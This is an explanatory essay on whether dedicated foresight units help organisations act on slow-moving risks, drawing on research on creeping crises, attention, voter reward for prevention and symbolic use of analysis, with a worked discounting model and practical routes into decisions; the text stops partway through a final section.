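# Whether Dedicated Foresight Units Change How Organisations Respond to Slow-Moving Risks

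## What is a foresight unit, and what is a slow-moving risk?

A foresight unit is a standing team whose main job is to study possible future developments for an organisation's decision-makers. Governments, parliaments, companies and some AI laboratories have set them up. Most are small. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2022) counted just over 40 full-time staff at Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian federal government's unit, and ranked it among the world's largest public foresight bodies. A foresight unit can warn, explain and suggest, but it usually has no money to spend on the problems it studies and no authority over the people who do.

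A foresight unit may change decisions, so that the organisation acts earlier or differently than it would have if nobody had the job of looking ahead. Or it may produce analysis that senior people receive and then set aside as they turn to more urgent business. Practitioners take the second possibility seriously. Airmic, the risk managers' association for the UK and Ireland, says in its guide *Emerging risks* (2025) that organisations commonly invest in risk management and then make too little use of it in decisions. In *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) warn that there is always a risk of gathering useful information that nobody follows up, and think the risk may be higher when no decision-maker asked for the work. These remarks are not measurements, but they come from people with an interest in speaking well of the field.

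### Slow-moving risks

A slow-moving risk is a threat that builds up over years, with no date by which someone must act. For example, the iron water mains under an old city corrode a little each year, but the water company has no deadline for replacing them. Corrosion causes a leak in one street and low pressure in another, and the company can repair each leak without assessing the whole network. By the time everyone can see the problem, fixing it takes decades.

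Crisis researchers have a near-equivalent term, "creeping crisis". *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) starts from an older scheme that sorts crises by how quickly they begin and end. Some, such as the Cuban missile crisis, begin and end fast. Others begin suddenly and end slowly, or build slowly and then resolve quickly. A creeping crisis begins and ends slowly. It has a long incubation period, produces occasional incidents that look unconnected, and may continue after the worst seems over. The paper's examples include climate change, the build-up of personal data held by companies and governments, and bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics because doctors prescribe too many.

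The term "late visibility" can mislead, because a slow-moving risk is seldom invisible. In the Netherlands, experts had warned for years about the scale and violence of the drug trade. According to Boin and colleagues, politicians had not made organised crime a priority before September 2019, when an assassin shot the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his home in Amsterdam. Specialists knew about the threat long before there was a shared sense that it was urgent. So a foresight unit that only detects such a risk may add little, since somebody in the organisation often knows about it already.

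Boin and colleagues' definition of a creeping crisis includes only threats that the authorities have addressed partly or insufficiently. This suits the study of failure but not a test of foresight units, because it excludes any slow threat that an organisation dealt with in good time, and those are the cases in which a unit might have worked. The plainer definition, gradual growth and no deadline, includes threats whether or not anyone responded to them.

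A sudden shock, such as a warehouse fire, has a start, an end and an emergency response, and it gets attention whether or not anyone predicted it. In its planning, the UK Government distinguishes "acute" risks from "chronic" ones (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). Acute risks are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, while chronic risks gradually erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. Officials score each acute risk's impact from 1 to 5 and estimate its likelihood over two years for malicious threats and five years for the rest. Chronic risks are hard to assess this way because there is no discrete event whose likelihood officials could estimate. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025) therefore examines 26 of them separately, using an evidence review, workshops about possible futures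 and a map of how the risks affect one another.

The two kinds of risk are still connected. Climate change makes severe weather more likely, and antibiotic resistance makes outbreaks of infectious disease worse. A neglected slow risk often leads to a sudden event, and people can easily mistake the response to that event for a response to the underlying trend. For example, a water company might repair a burst main overnight without replacing its other ageing pipes.

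An emerging risk is a new or changing threat whose likelihood and size are still poorly understood, whether it develops quickly or slowly. When electric bicycles became common, landlords had few records to help them judge the danger of batteries charging in hallways, and a battery fire takes minutes. Airmic points out that emerging risks can materialise quickly, and that some are old risks in new conditions where past understanding no longer holds. Corroding water mains, by contrast, are a slow-moving risk that is thoroughly understood. Some risks are both slow-moving and emerging. For example, the UK Government lists the effects of AI among its chronic risks, and few people would claim to know their size.

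### What a unit does

The wider practice is strategic foresight, which the OECD defines as the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making". Unlike forecasting, it does not try to pick the most likely future. Horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change that could matter to an organisation, is one part of strategic foresight, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, objects that scanning involves no debate or strategy-building, and that an organisation can automate it and run it entirely on its own. A team that only scans may fill a database with signs of change without forming a view on what anyone should do about them.

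In a typical cycle, a foresight unit works through three questions: what is changing, what does it mean for us, and what do we do now? The Government Office for Science sets these questions for British civil servants in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024).

Foresight staff begin by collecting signals. They read research papers, news, patents and official statistics, go to conferences and interview people. Software now does much of the gathering. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* adds patent analysis, crowd forecasting and generative AI to the usual sources. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, a review of 129 exercises carried out between 2020 and 2025, still lists interpreting early signals as a challenge.

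Next comes sorting. Wintle and colleagues describe a procedure that conservation scientists repeat every year:

1. About 25 experts search independently for several months, and each submits two to five issues without a name attached.
2. The whole group scores every issue anonymously for novelty, plausibility and potential impact.
3. The best-scoring issues, perhaps twice as many as the final list will hold, go back to the participants. Each person investigates about five, usually outside their own specialism, so that they bring fewer preconceptions.
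4. The group discusses the shortlist at a workshop and scores it again. The top 15 appear in a scientific journal.

The anonymity and the second round of scoring are meant to keep confident or famous participants from deciding what makes the list. But the procedure favours new issues, and participants check whether each one is just an old issue repackaged, so a familiar problem such as corroding pipes would score badly. What Wintle and colleagues call issue-centred scanning suits slow-moving risks better, though it is duller work and harder to present as a discovery. The team follows a problem it has already identified and looks for further signals that confirm or contradict it.

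The unit then builds scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of plausible futures that an organisation uses to test its plans. A common method takes two important uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, and combines them to make four scenarios. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (Government Office for Science, 2025) gives an example based on whether the UK leads or follows in innovation and whether nations are open or closed to one another. The team can then test an existing policy against each scenario to see where it fails, and whether it depends on one particular future coming about.

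Finally, the unit briefs decision-makers, perhaps through a report, a presentation or a workshop in which they go through the scenarios themselves. The Futures Toolkit favours involving them from the start over handing them a finished document. A team can test a policy in a day with ready-made scenarios, but building a shared vision from scratch is likely to take several months.

### Where units came from and where they sit

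Foresight methods are older than most foresight units. In the 1950s researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian institute that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Also at RAND, Herman Kahn used scenarios to think through nuclear war. In France the philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger founded a centre in 1957 for what he called *prospective*, a school of thought that treated the future as something to choose and build rather than predict. The oil company Shell brought scenarios into business planning around 1970.

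Public units take three main forms. The examples below, collected by Prítyi and colleagues, date from about 2021. Some governments have a central team close to the top. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures sat in the Prime Minister's Office, and Policy Horizons Canada answered to a committee of deputy ministers, the country's most senior civil servants. Other teams work inside a single department. Singapore's finance ministry had one with a mandate to feed futures work into the ministry's budgeting, which put it unusually close to spending decisions. The third form is a parliamentary or independent body. Estonia set up its Foresight Centre in parliament by law. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency draws its funds from ministries but has independent status, and more than a third of its 240 employees did some foresight work. In a company, the team more often sits beside the board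 or within a strategy or risk department.

The choice of form involves a trade-off between access to leaders and freedom to challenge them. A team close to the prime minister or chief executive can get a hearing, but it also has reason to avoid telling them unwelcome things. An independent body can speak freely, but leaders have no obligation to listen. Prítyi and colleagues think a central team can keep its freedom to challenge if leaders trust it and understand its purpose, and they cite Singapore as an example.

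### From signal to outcome

Six steps connect an early sign of trouble to any reduction in harm: signal, analysis, attention, decision, money and outcome. Suppose the water company has a foresight unit.

| Link | At the water company | How the chain can break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | Repair crews log more leaks in the oldest pipes | Nobody compares one district's log with another's |
| Analysis | The unit works out that the network is ageing faster than crews replace it | The unit cannot say how much this matters, or by when |
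| Attention | The board spends an hour on the finding | A burst main takes up the hour |
| Decision | The board resolves to double the replacement rate | The board "notes" the report |
| Money | The next budget pays for extra crews and pipe | The target stands and the budget stays as it was |
| Outcome | There are fewer bursts 20 years later | The crews dug up the wrong pipes |

If each of the five steps after the signal had a 70% chance of following from the one before, a signal would lead to a better outcome only about 17% of the time. The 70% is hypothetical, but the way the chances multiply is a reason not to expect much from improving the analysis alone.

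Researchers who study how governments use evidence have described similar chains. *Knowledge in process?*, a study of epidemiology and local health policy, sets out seven stages that Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky proposed in 1980: reception, cognition, reference, effort, adoption, implementation and impact. Funding is not a separate stage, but it should be for slow-moving risks, because an organisation can announce a target for 2045 while spending almost nothing. The final outcome may come after everyone involved has retired, so decisions and budgets are usually the last stages anyone can check.

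Analysis can also have an effect without changing a decision. The literature on research use distinguishes three kinds of use, whose names vary slightly. The first, direct use (often called "instrumental"), changes a specific decision, for example when the board doubles the replacement rate because of the unit's paper. The second, indirect or "conceptual" use, changes how people think about a problem without changing any decision that can be traced to it. For example, the board stops counting leaks and starts asking about the age of the network, which may influence a decision about something else some years later. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for measuring the influence of research on policy, treats this effect as tangible and potentially measurable, though its link to policy change is indirect.

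Symbolic use means that an organisation keeps or cites the analysis to show diligence, or to justify a choice it has already made. Boswell (2014), a political scientist, separates two varieties. In legitimising use, an organisation gains credibility from being seen to have expertise, as when the water company describes its foresight unit in the annual report. In substantiating use, it cites the findings to support a position it already holds. In a third variety, which matters a great deal for slow risks, an organisation can use the existence of a study as a reason to wait for its results. Outsiders find it hard to tell symbolic use from genuine use, since both produce the same citations and the same praise from ministers. *Looking both ways* adds that policy-makers may not admit to symbolic use, or even be aware of it.

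Anyone claiming that a unit made a difference therefore has to answer three questions. Is there a traceable decision? Would it have happened without the unit? What else could explain it? For the water company, evidence of a traceable decision would be a board minute or budget line dated after the unit's paper and connected to it. Judging whether the decision would have happened anyway requires a comparison, perhaps with a similar company that had the same leaks and no unit, or with the company's own draft plans from before the paper. The answer may be partial, for example that the decision would have come anyway, but five years later. Other possible explanations include a new regulation, a change of chief executive or a major burst main in the week before the vote.

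Few claims about foresight units have evidence of that sort. *Mutual Learning Exercise Foresight State of Play*, a background paper for an exchange between national governments, acknowledges that its evidence on the impact of foresight comes from self-assessments and qualitative reviews. Prítyi and colleagues call Singapore's system extremely successful, but their study draws on interviews with foresight practitioners, who they acknowledge are not a representative sample. Estonia's Foresight Centre compares its old scenarios with what happened. This is a good habit, but it tests whether the scenarios were useful descriptions of the future, not whether anybody acted on them.

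The three questions are a demanding test of foresight units, and in one respect an unfair one. The Futures Toolkit says that the benefits of foresight work are often that bad ideas are avoided and assumptions are brought into the open, and that it will be hard to prove the connection afterwards. That is surely right, because when an official quietly drops a plan, there is no record of it. A missing paper trail is therefore only weak evidence that a unit had no influence. The evidence is stronger when the unit has worked for many years on a risk its organisation knew about and nobody can point to a budget that moved.

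## Why do organisations put off risks they already know about?

Delay is sometimes the right choice. A water company that knows its mains are corroding may need to repair a treatment works in worse condition first, and replacing a pipe with 30 good years left wastes money. Delay is harder to explain when people inside the organisation know about the danger, have an affordable remedy and think waiting is a mistake.

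Organisations that put off known risks can suffer what the negotiation specialists Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call a "predictable surprise", a disaster that catches people out although they already had all the information they needed to see it coming. According to American City & County's notice of their book, *EXTRA, EXTRA/Predicting the predictable surprise*, they blame a mixture of cognitive, organisational and political biases, and use the September 11 attacks and the collapse of Enron as examples. In a 2005 review, *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins*, a blogger objects that their case rests largely on two examples. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because investigators can often find the memo that predicted a disaster, but few people look for memos about disasters that never came. We therefore can't use such cases to estimate how often it is a mistake to ignore a warning.

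In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman describes what happens when a warning arrives. People see something they can't interpret, are already very busy and don't expect bad news to make them happier, so they don't find out more. He thinks this is often somewhere between failing to notice and noticing but failing to act. If so, repeating the warning may not help much.

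### Too much to attend to

Herbert Simon argued in 1947 that people can attend to only a few things at a time, and that organisations strongly influence which ones. Ocasio's *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) developed this into a theory of how companies behave. In this theory, decision-makers' actions depend on the issues and answers they focus on, and their focus depends on their situation. The firm's rules, resources and relationships shape that situation by distributing people and problems among its meetings, reports and procedures.

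Ocasio gives the example of a committee meeting, where the agenda, length, response deadline and even location affect what members think about. A meeting held at a factory, for instance, will bring production problems to mind. A slow-moving risk has no deadline, so the committee can always move it to the next meeting, where it will again compete with items that have one. Ocasio also expects firms to favour answers that their existing routines and resources supply. A water company has a repair crew to call when a main bursts, but it may have no routine or crew for dealing with an ageing network.

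A risk also needs attention after it first gets onto the agenda. Ocasio counts an executive committee's adoption of a strategic plan as one organisational move. Carrying out the plan takes many others, and each has to get somebody's attention. His article explains how a board can sincerely endorse a plan and then do very little about it, but it is theory assembled from earlier research, with no new data on firms.

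In a related argument about the American government, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that policymakers have too much information. Agencies, lobbyists, academics and journalists press it on them, and it ranges from reliable to heavily biased. Policymakers struggle to sift it and decide which problems to address first. Specialists who dominate one policy area also filter out whatever doesn't fit their view of it, as when the people pursuing higher farm output ignored what pesticides did to the environment.

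The result is what Jones and Baumgartner call disproportionate information processing. Government neglects some signals and overweights others, so policy changes in irregular bursts. They trace this to the limits of human cognition and consider it unavoidable in any complex institution. They insist that democracies do eventually respond to information, but for a risk that takes decades to reverse, that response may come too late. Even a good report from a foresight unit adds to the information government has to process.

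### Nobody's job

A warning needs a decision owner, meaning the person or body with the authority and money to act on it. Ocasio points out that job roles let people concentrate on certain problems and ignore others. That is mostly why organisations have roles, but it leaves some problems without an owner. At the water company, the repairs manager is responsible for how quickly leaks are fixed and the finance director for this year's budget, but neither is responsible for the age of the network.

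Having several owners for a risk can be as bad as having none. Meyer and Rowan (1977) observe in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations take on professions and programmes whose responsibilities overlap. In their example, many parties, from governments to individual teachers, may say that they decide the school curriculum. If the question were who should pay for an unpopular repair, each party would probably name another. This is an inference from general theories of organisation, and the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence on voters.

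### Prevention that nobody sees

It is hard to get credit for preventing a problem, because when prevention works, nothing happens. Repenning and Sterman (2001) made this point in the title of their article on process improvement in firms, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. A water company's board can count the burst mains its crews repaired last winter, but to value the bursts they prevented, it has to estimate how many more there would have been.

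In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward politicians for preparing for disasters. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage. They divided the spending into relief after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They then tested whether the president's party did better in counties where either kind of spending had risen over the preceding three years, controlling for lasting differences between counties, national swings in each election and the previous vote.

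Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the party, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

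Yet the preparedness money was well spent. By their estimate, $1 of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over its useful life, after discounting and wear. Their standard error implies a wide 95% range for the $7 figure, roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. Both figures are averages over projects government had already chosen, and the next project might do less good.

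Federal spending showed the same pattern as the votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the run-up to the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent only 5 cents, even counting firefighting grants aimed mostly at terrorism as preparedness. These figures don't prove that voters caused the shift, but officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that it came about partly because critics of earlier disaster responses had focused on failures to help the victims.

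In their data, voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, brought the president's party no detectable gain in votes. This complicates the usual summary that voters like cures and dislike prevention. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can barely distinguish indifference to prevention from indifference to any spending that isn't paid directly to people.

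Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters want prevention. In 2021 they surveyed 2,932 American adults, explained the difference between prevention and relief, and warned that more spending might mean higher taxes. When respondents had to choose a priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% relief. They also described imaginary governors seeking re-election. Governors who raised prevention spending gained 3.3 times as much support as those who raised relief spending, although both groups had increased taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. A second survey in 2023 again found a strong preference for prevention, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain the 2021 results.

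Supporting disaster preparedness in a survey doesn't commit people to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums on preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a disaster, but the results suggest that the public does care about preparedness.

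The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but don't know who has provided it. The survey told respondents what each governor had done, and real voters seldom have that information. However, Healy and Malhotra found that larger projects, which should be easier to notice, earned no more votes than small ones. This counts a little against the explanation, though they had no measure of press coverage. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

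A disaster can draw attention to prevention for a while. In January 2005 California's water department published a warning about the state's flood defences, and experts described the levees in the Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In New Orleans, attention faded quickly. Healy and Malhotra report that 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as a top rebuilding priority in late 2006, while in a mid-2008 survey only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. After an earlier disaster, Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government set out to improve the city's levees by 1978, but the completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when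 Katrina struck.

### Short terms and distant benefits

People who explain neglected risks often start with the electoral calendar. A politician who faces voters in two years has reason to prefer benefits that arrive in one, and a chief executive who expects to leave in four years has a similar incentive. Healy and Malhotra found less support for this explanation than one might expect, at least on the voters' side. Voters did not reward projects that started and finished within one presidential term, as they should have if they withheld credit because prevention outlasts the politicians who fund it. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, though it should have had a larger effect if voters simply had short memories.

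These tests cover only voters, so they don't show how politicians and managers behave. An official may neglect a 15-year problem because their term will end first, even if no voter thinks that way. Short terms of office therefore remain a plausible cause, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests.

Even if everyone stayed in post for life, organisations would have reason to delay action that has costs now and benefits later, because they discount the future. They do so partly for the good reason that money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere. At 5% a year, a £100 loss in 15 years counts as about £48 today. Impatience could push the figure lower, but people may be less impatient about public problems than about their own money. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Gattig and Hendrickx, which found that the habit of dismissing uncertain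 future consequences was much weaker, or absent, when people thought about environmental policy, though other researchers disagree.

### Units for show

Meyer and Rowan give a reason to doubt the assumption made so far that the organisation wants its foresight unit to succeed. They wanted to explain why organisations have so many formal departments and procedures when researchers keep finding that daily work bears little relation to them. They argue that organisations adopt structures that the surrounding society regards as proper. Having a safety department, for example, makes a company look responsible rather than negligent to courts, insurers and investors. This legitimacy brings in money and improves the company's chance of survival, whether or not the department makes anyone safer.

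A structure adopted for this reason may get in the way of practical work, so the organisation keeps the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers set vague goals, avoid inspecting results and leave staff to solve practical problems informally. In an example that could also describe foresight work, companies commission econometric analyses that "no one may read, understand, or believe", because the analyses reassure investors. If a plan later fails, managers can use the analyses to show that they acted prudently.

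Decoupling, in which an organisation's formal structures have little effect on its daily work, is more likely where results are hard to judge, and advice about the 2040s is especially hard to judge. Where customers can easily judge the product, efficiency matters more and appearances less, so decoupling is harder to sustain. Imitation may add to the effect. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that in highly structured fields, organisations' individual attempts to deal rationally with uncertainty often make them more alike. A ministry might set up a foresight unit because other ministries have one.

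If this is right, some foresight units exist for show. They would probably appear in annual reports but have little to do with the budget process, and nobody would check closely whether they work. Organisations would normally use their research symbolically, in the way Boswell describes. But Meyer and Rowan offered these ideas as propositions to be tested, and some of the signs are ambiguous. A useful unit may also lack a proper evaluation because prevention is hard to measure. A better test would be how leaders respond when the unit brings them a credible finding that is expensive to act on.

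Meyer and Rowan did not think such arrangements were fraudulent. They expected the people involved to act in good faith and work hard behind the scenes to make things function. A chief executive may create a unit to impress investors and then hire people who take the job seriously, and some of their work may influence the organisation's decisions.

### When a better warning changes nothing

A small calculation shows how an honest, competent unit can persuade everybody and still have no effect. Suppose the water company can spend £10 million now to strengthen a large main. If it doesn't, the main may fail in 15 years and cause £400 million of damage. All these figures are invented. Acting pays the decision owner if

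s × p × L / (1 + r)^T > C

where C is the cost now, L the loss, p the probability that the owner gives to it, T the number of years until it happens and r the discount rate, here 5%. The remaining term, s, is the share of the loss that counts for the owner. Customers, insurers and future managers bear much of the damage, and the owner may have retired by then, so s can be well below 1. Short terms of office, unclear ownership and invisible prevention all lower it.

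At a discount rate of 5% a year, a £400 million loss in 15 years is worth about £192 million today. Society bears the whole loss (s = 1), so the work is worth doing if the probability of the loss is above 10/192, or about 5.2%. For a chief executive with s = 0.2, the same loss counts as only £38 million, so acting is in their interest only if the probability is above 26%.

After reading the foresight unit's analysis, the chief executive raises their estimate of the probability from 3% to 15%. For society, the expected loss in today's money rises from £5.8 million to £28.9 million, which exceeds the £10 million cost of acting, so acting is now better than waiting. For the chief executive, the expected loss rises from £1.2 million to £5.8 million, which is still less than the cost. The chief executive therefore still waits, even though nobody involved is ignorant or irrational.

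Changing the owner's position works better, as the table shows.

| Situation | Probability above which the owner acts | Does a belief of 15% lead to action? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case (s = 0.2, C = £10 million) | 26.0% | No |
| The owner answers for more of the loss (s = 0.35) | 14.9% | Only just |
| The owner answers for half the loss (s = 0.5) | 10.4% | Yes |
| Someone else pays half the cost (C = £5 million) | 13.0% | Yes |
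| The loss is 3 years away, not 15 | 14.5% | Only just |

The last row helps explain why known risks get attention so late. With s = 0.2 and a belief of 15%, the owner will wait until the loss is less than about 3.7 years away. That may leave enough time for a job that takes six months, but replacing a network of pipes takes decades. If s is below about 0.052, no warning can work, because acting isn't worthwhile for the owner even when the loss is certain.

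The model has one loss on one date, while a slow-moving risk usually does its damage gradually. It assumes that the spending removes the risk entirely and that the company learns nothing by waiting, although a year of leak data might be worth having. It ignores professional pride and concern for other people, which motivate many managers. It also treats s as fixed, when news coverage of a burst main could double it overnight. The result is sensitive to the discount rate as well. At 1%, the owner's threshold falls to about 14.5%, and the unit's work would change the decision. Doing the calculation also takes attention, which Ocasio says is scarce.

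### What better information can cure

Better information can end a delay caused by ignorance of the risk, provided the owner already has enough at stake. With s at 0.5, the analysis that failed above would have succeeded, because a rise from 3% to 15% crosses the owner's threshold of 10.4%. A unit can also help by finding a cheaper remedy or showing that the loss will come sooner than people thought.

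Prevention can also be made partly more visible, but the information people lack is often about the remedy and who paid for it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research which found that people opposed the spending because they lacked information or had misconceptions about the advantages of preparing, not because they lacked experience with disasters. A programme called Project Impact suggests what publicity might do. In the late 1990s FEMA gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local preparedness, and involved residents and businesses in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% more favourable in those counties than elsewhere, though they could not rule out other differences between the places. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February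 2001. A good poll could correct politicians who underestimate public support for prevention.

More information does not solve a shortage of attention, and can make it worse. Baumgartner and Jones later described a "paradox of search", which the Comparative Agendas Project's *Baumgartner and Jones' newest book* summarises: policymakers who don't look for problems will miss some that need action, but those who search thoroughly will almost certainly find new ones, each a possible reason for another government programme. A foresight unit's job is to search for problems, so unless it also helps leaders decide what to drop, it may increase the number of issues competing with its own warnings for attention.

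To overcome short terms, unclear ownership and costs that fall on the wrong budget, an organisation has to change who answers for the loss or who pays for the remedy, for example through a legal duty or a ring-fenced fund. Better information does not solve these problems. Where leaders keep a foresight unit for show, better analysis may even help them go on doing nothing, because they can cite a more impressive report as evidence that they are taking the risk seriously.

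## How is a foresight unit meant to reach a decision?

A warning can change a decision only if it reaches whoever is responsible for the decision before they make it. Foresight units often fail to deliver warnings in time. In the OECD working paper *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight*, Monteiro and Dal Borgo (2023) call the distance between foresight expertise and policy action the "impact gap". Tõnurist and Orlik, in *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations*, also find that governments don't connect foresight work closely enough with policy development.

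Much of the practical advice on closing the gap comes from two other works. The UK's Government Office for Science commissioned the first, the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), which studies eight countries. The second, George's *Embedding Strategic Foresight into Strategic Planning and Management* (2025), examines four units and makes 27 recommendations.

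A hypothetical country with 5 million workers illustrates the advice. Each year 100,000 people retire and 80,000 start work, so the workforce shrinks by 20,000, or 0.4%. Hardly anyone notices the change in a single year, but after 15 years the country has lost 300,000 workers, enough to affect hospitals, care homes and the tax authority. The statistics office can foresee this decline because most of the people who will start work in those 15 years have already been born.

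### Meetings, plans and budgets

The simplest way for a foresight unit to feed into decisions is to have a reserved place on a senior committee's agenda. Policy Horizons Canada, for example, has its committee of deputy ministers. In Singapore, permanent secretaries, the top civil servants in each ministry, sit on the advisory board of the Centre for Strategic Futures, according to the centre's *Foresight for Governance in Singapore* (2019). George would go further and give foresight staff seats on the top strategy committees.

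The chair has to keep the unit's slot on the committee's agenda when something urgent comes up, and the unit has to bring a paper with options for the committee to choose between. In the made-up country, these might be a later pension age, more immigration and more childcare. Somebody then has to record in the minutes who will do what, and by when.

Often the committee only discusses the foresight work. From 2012, Britain's most senior civil servant championed horizon scanning through an advisory group that could commission more of it. By autumn 2020, the School of International Futures reports, permanent secretaries were discussing the future at monthly "Strategy Seminars", but a seminar doesn't oblige anyone to act. A formal rule may not help either. Nearly all standing committees of the US House of Representatives have been required to do forecasting since 1974, and very few do.

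A unit can also time its work to fit the planning cycle. Every four years the US Coast Guard scans intensively for signs of change and writes a foresight report for its incoming commandant, who then issues a strategic plan. Finland's ministries review the future of their own fields a year before each election. For this to work, the head of planning has to make foresight a compulsory step, and the finance ministry has to ask departments how their spending bids would cope with fewer workers. Otherwise, George warns, nobody will consider foresight when allocating resources. He also wants foresight included in annual reviews, so that officials reconsider plans already under way.

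Planners seem to manage this more often than finance ministries do. The School found that most treasuries make long-term projections, but found none that used its powers to make government look ahead before deciding where to invest. This is odd, because the futures unit in Singapore's finance ministry has a budgeting mandate, and the School doesn't explain whether that mandate ever affected spending. Lateness is a more ordinary failure, and Monteiro and Dal Borgo list it among the main obstacles. Even a good workforce report is little use in setting a budget if it arrives a month after the budget bids close.

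### Starting from the owner's problem

The person who will make a decision is more likely to read foresight work if they commissioned it. The commission should therefore come from that person, and should name the decision and its date. For example, the health minister might ask how many nurses the country will lack in 2040, because she has to set the number of training places in March. Singapore's Centre takes on fairly near-term questions as well as distant ones, partly to keep policymakers' support.

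However, owners mostly ask about problems they already have. In a policy brief for the United Nations, Maharjan (2026) argues that a unit should also raise risks its leaders may miss. Policy Horizons Canada, for example, began studying social trends when policymakers cared mainly about the economy and national security, so it had work to show them by the time they became interested. A popular unit may also get too many requests. At a workshop the School held, one participant complained that people overload units with other tasks, "paralysing the foresight".

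Testing an existing policy against scenarios also starts from something the owner cares about. The team that runs the policy has to list the policy's assumptions and write down what it would change. A hospital-building programme might assume that the country can recruit 30,000 nurses, some of them from abroad. That assumption fails in a scenario where richer neighbours are short of nurses too. The foresight unit can supply the scenarios and run the workshop, but the policy's owner has to attend because nobody else can amend the policy.

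These exercises commonly fail because people enjoy the workshop but don't change the policy. ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), a summary of research by Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni, lists this as a "translation challenge", in which a story about the future may not point to anything an official can do now. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of success. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures counts more than 8,000 officials who engaged with the country's national scenarios, including about 2,000 who played a game based on them. The Centre also reports that the exercise sent some policy reviews directly to agencies and led to working groups on specific issues such as the future of work, which is more informative than the attendance figures.

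### Trigger points

George recommends dashboards of indicators as an early warning system. An official watching a dashboard learns that a number has moved, but still has to decide whether to act. With a trigger point, the owner makes that decision in advance by agreeing on a threshold, who will measure the indicator, what action follows and how soon.

The hard part is setting the threshold early enough. Suppose public services in the made-up country begin to fail when the workforce drops below 4.8 million, which will happen in ten years. Raising the pension age takes six years: one to pass the law and five to give people notice. The process therefore has to start in year four, so the threshold has to be 4.92 million workers, or 4.94 million if the official figures come out a year late. The higher threshold is only 1.2% below the starting workforce, and few employers will have noticed a shortage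 by then.

Ministers can easily agree to a trigger while it requires nothing of them, then dispute the figures or move the threshold when it is met. They may be right to do so, since a later pension age could be a mistake if machines have taken over much of the work in the meantime. A sensible compromise is to let the minister cancel the action only if they give their reasons in public.

### Sponsors and former staff

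Foresight staff can't order a ministry to respond to a paper, but a senior sponsor can sometimes make it do so. The School found that central units always needed a broker between themselves and the people making policy. In Singapore and Malaysia the broker was a powerful individual, while in Canada it was mainly the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. The best-known sponsor is Peter Ho, who promoted long-term thinking in a series of posts over 34 years in Singapore's government. A sponsor has to be willing to use up some influence, for instance by ringing the permanent secretary who has ignored the workforce paper for three months, which is much more useful than opening the unit's annual conference.

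Sponsors also leave, and the School warns that a system built by one champion can be fragile. George advises winning over senior civil servants as well as politicians, because elections remove only the politicians.

The slowest route is to move foresight staff into line jobs, where they run a service or control a budget. An official who takes charge of nurse training after two years studying the ageing population doesn't need a briefing on ageing. Whoever manages civil service careers has to arrange such moves and make sure that time in the unit helps people get promoted. Singapore rotates officials from its Administrative Service, which supplies many of its senior civil servants, and the School reports that foresight skills count towards promotion there. Elsewhere, some of the School's interviewees felt that only other foresight specialists valued their skills. In that case people may stay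 in the unit because no one else wants them, or leave and stop using what they learned. Even when rotation succeeds, the unit loses experienced staff, and the result is mostly indirect use.

### One finding, two governments

Suppose two governments each have a good unit that reaches the same conclusion about the shrinking workforce, but only one unit has these routes.

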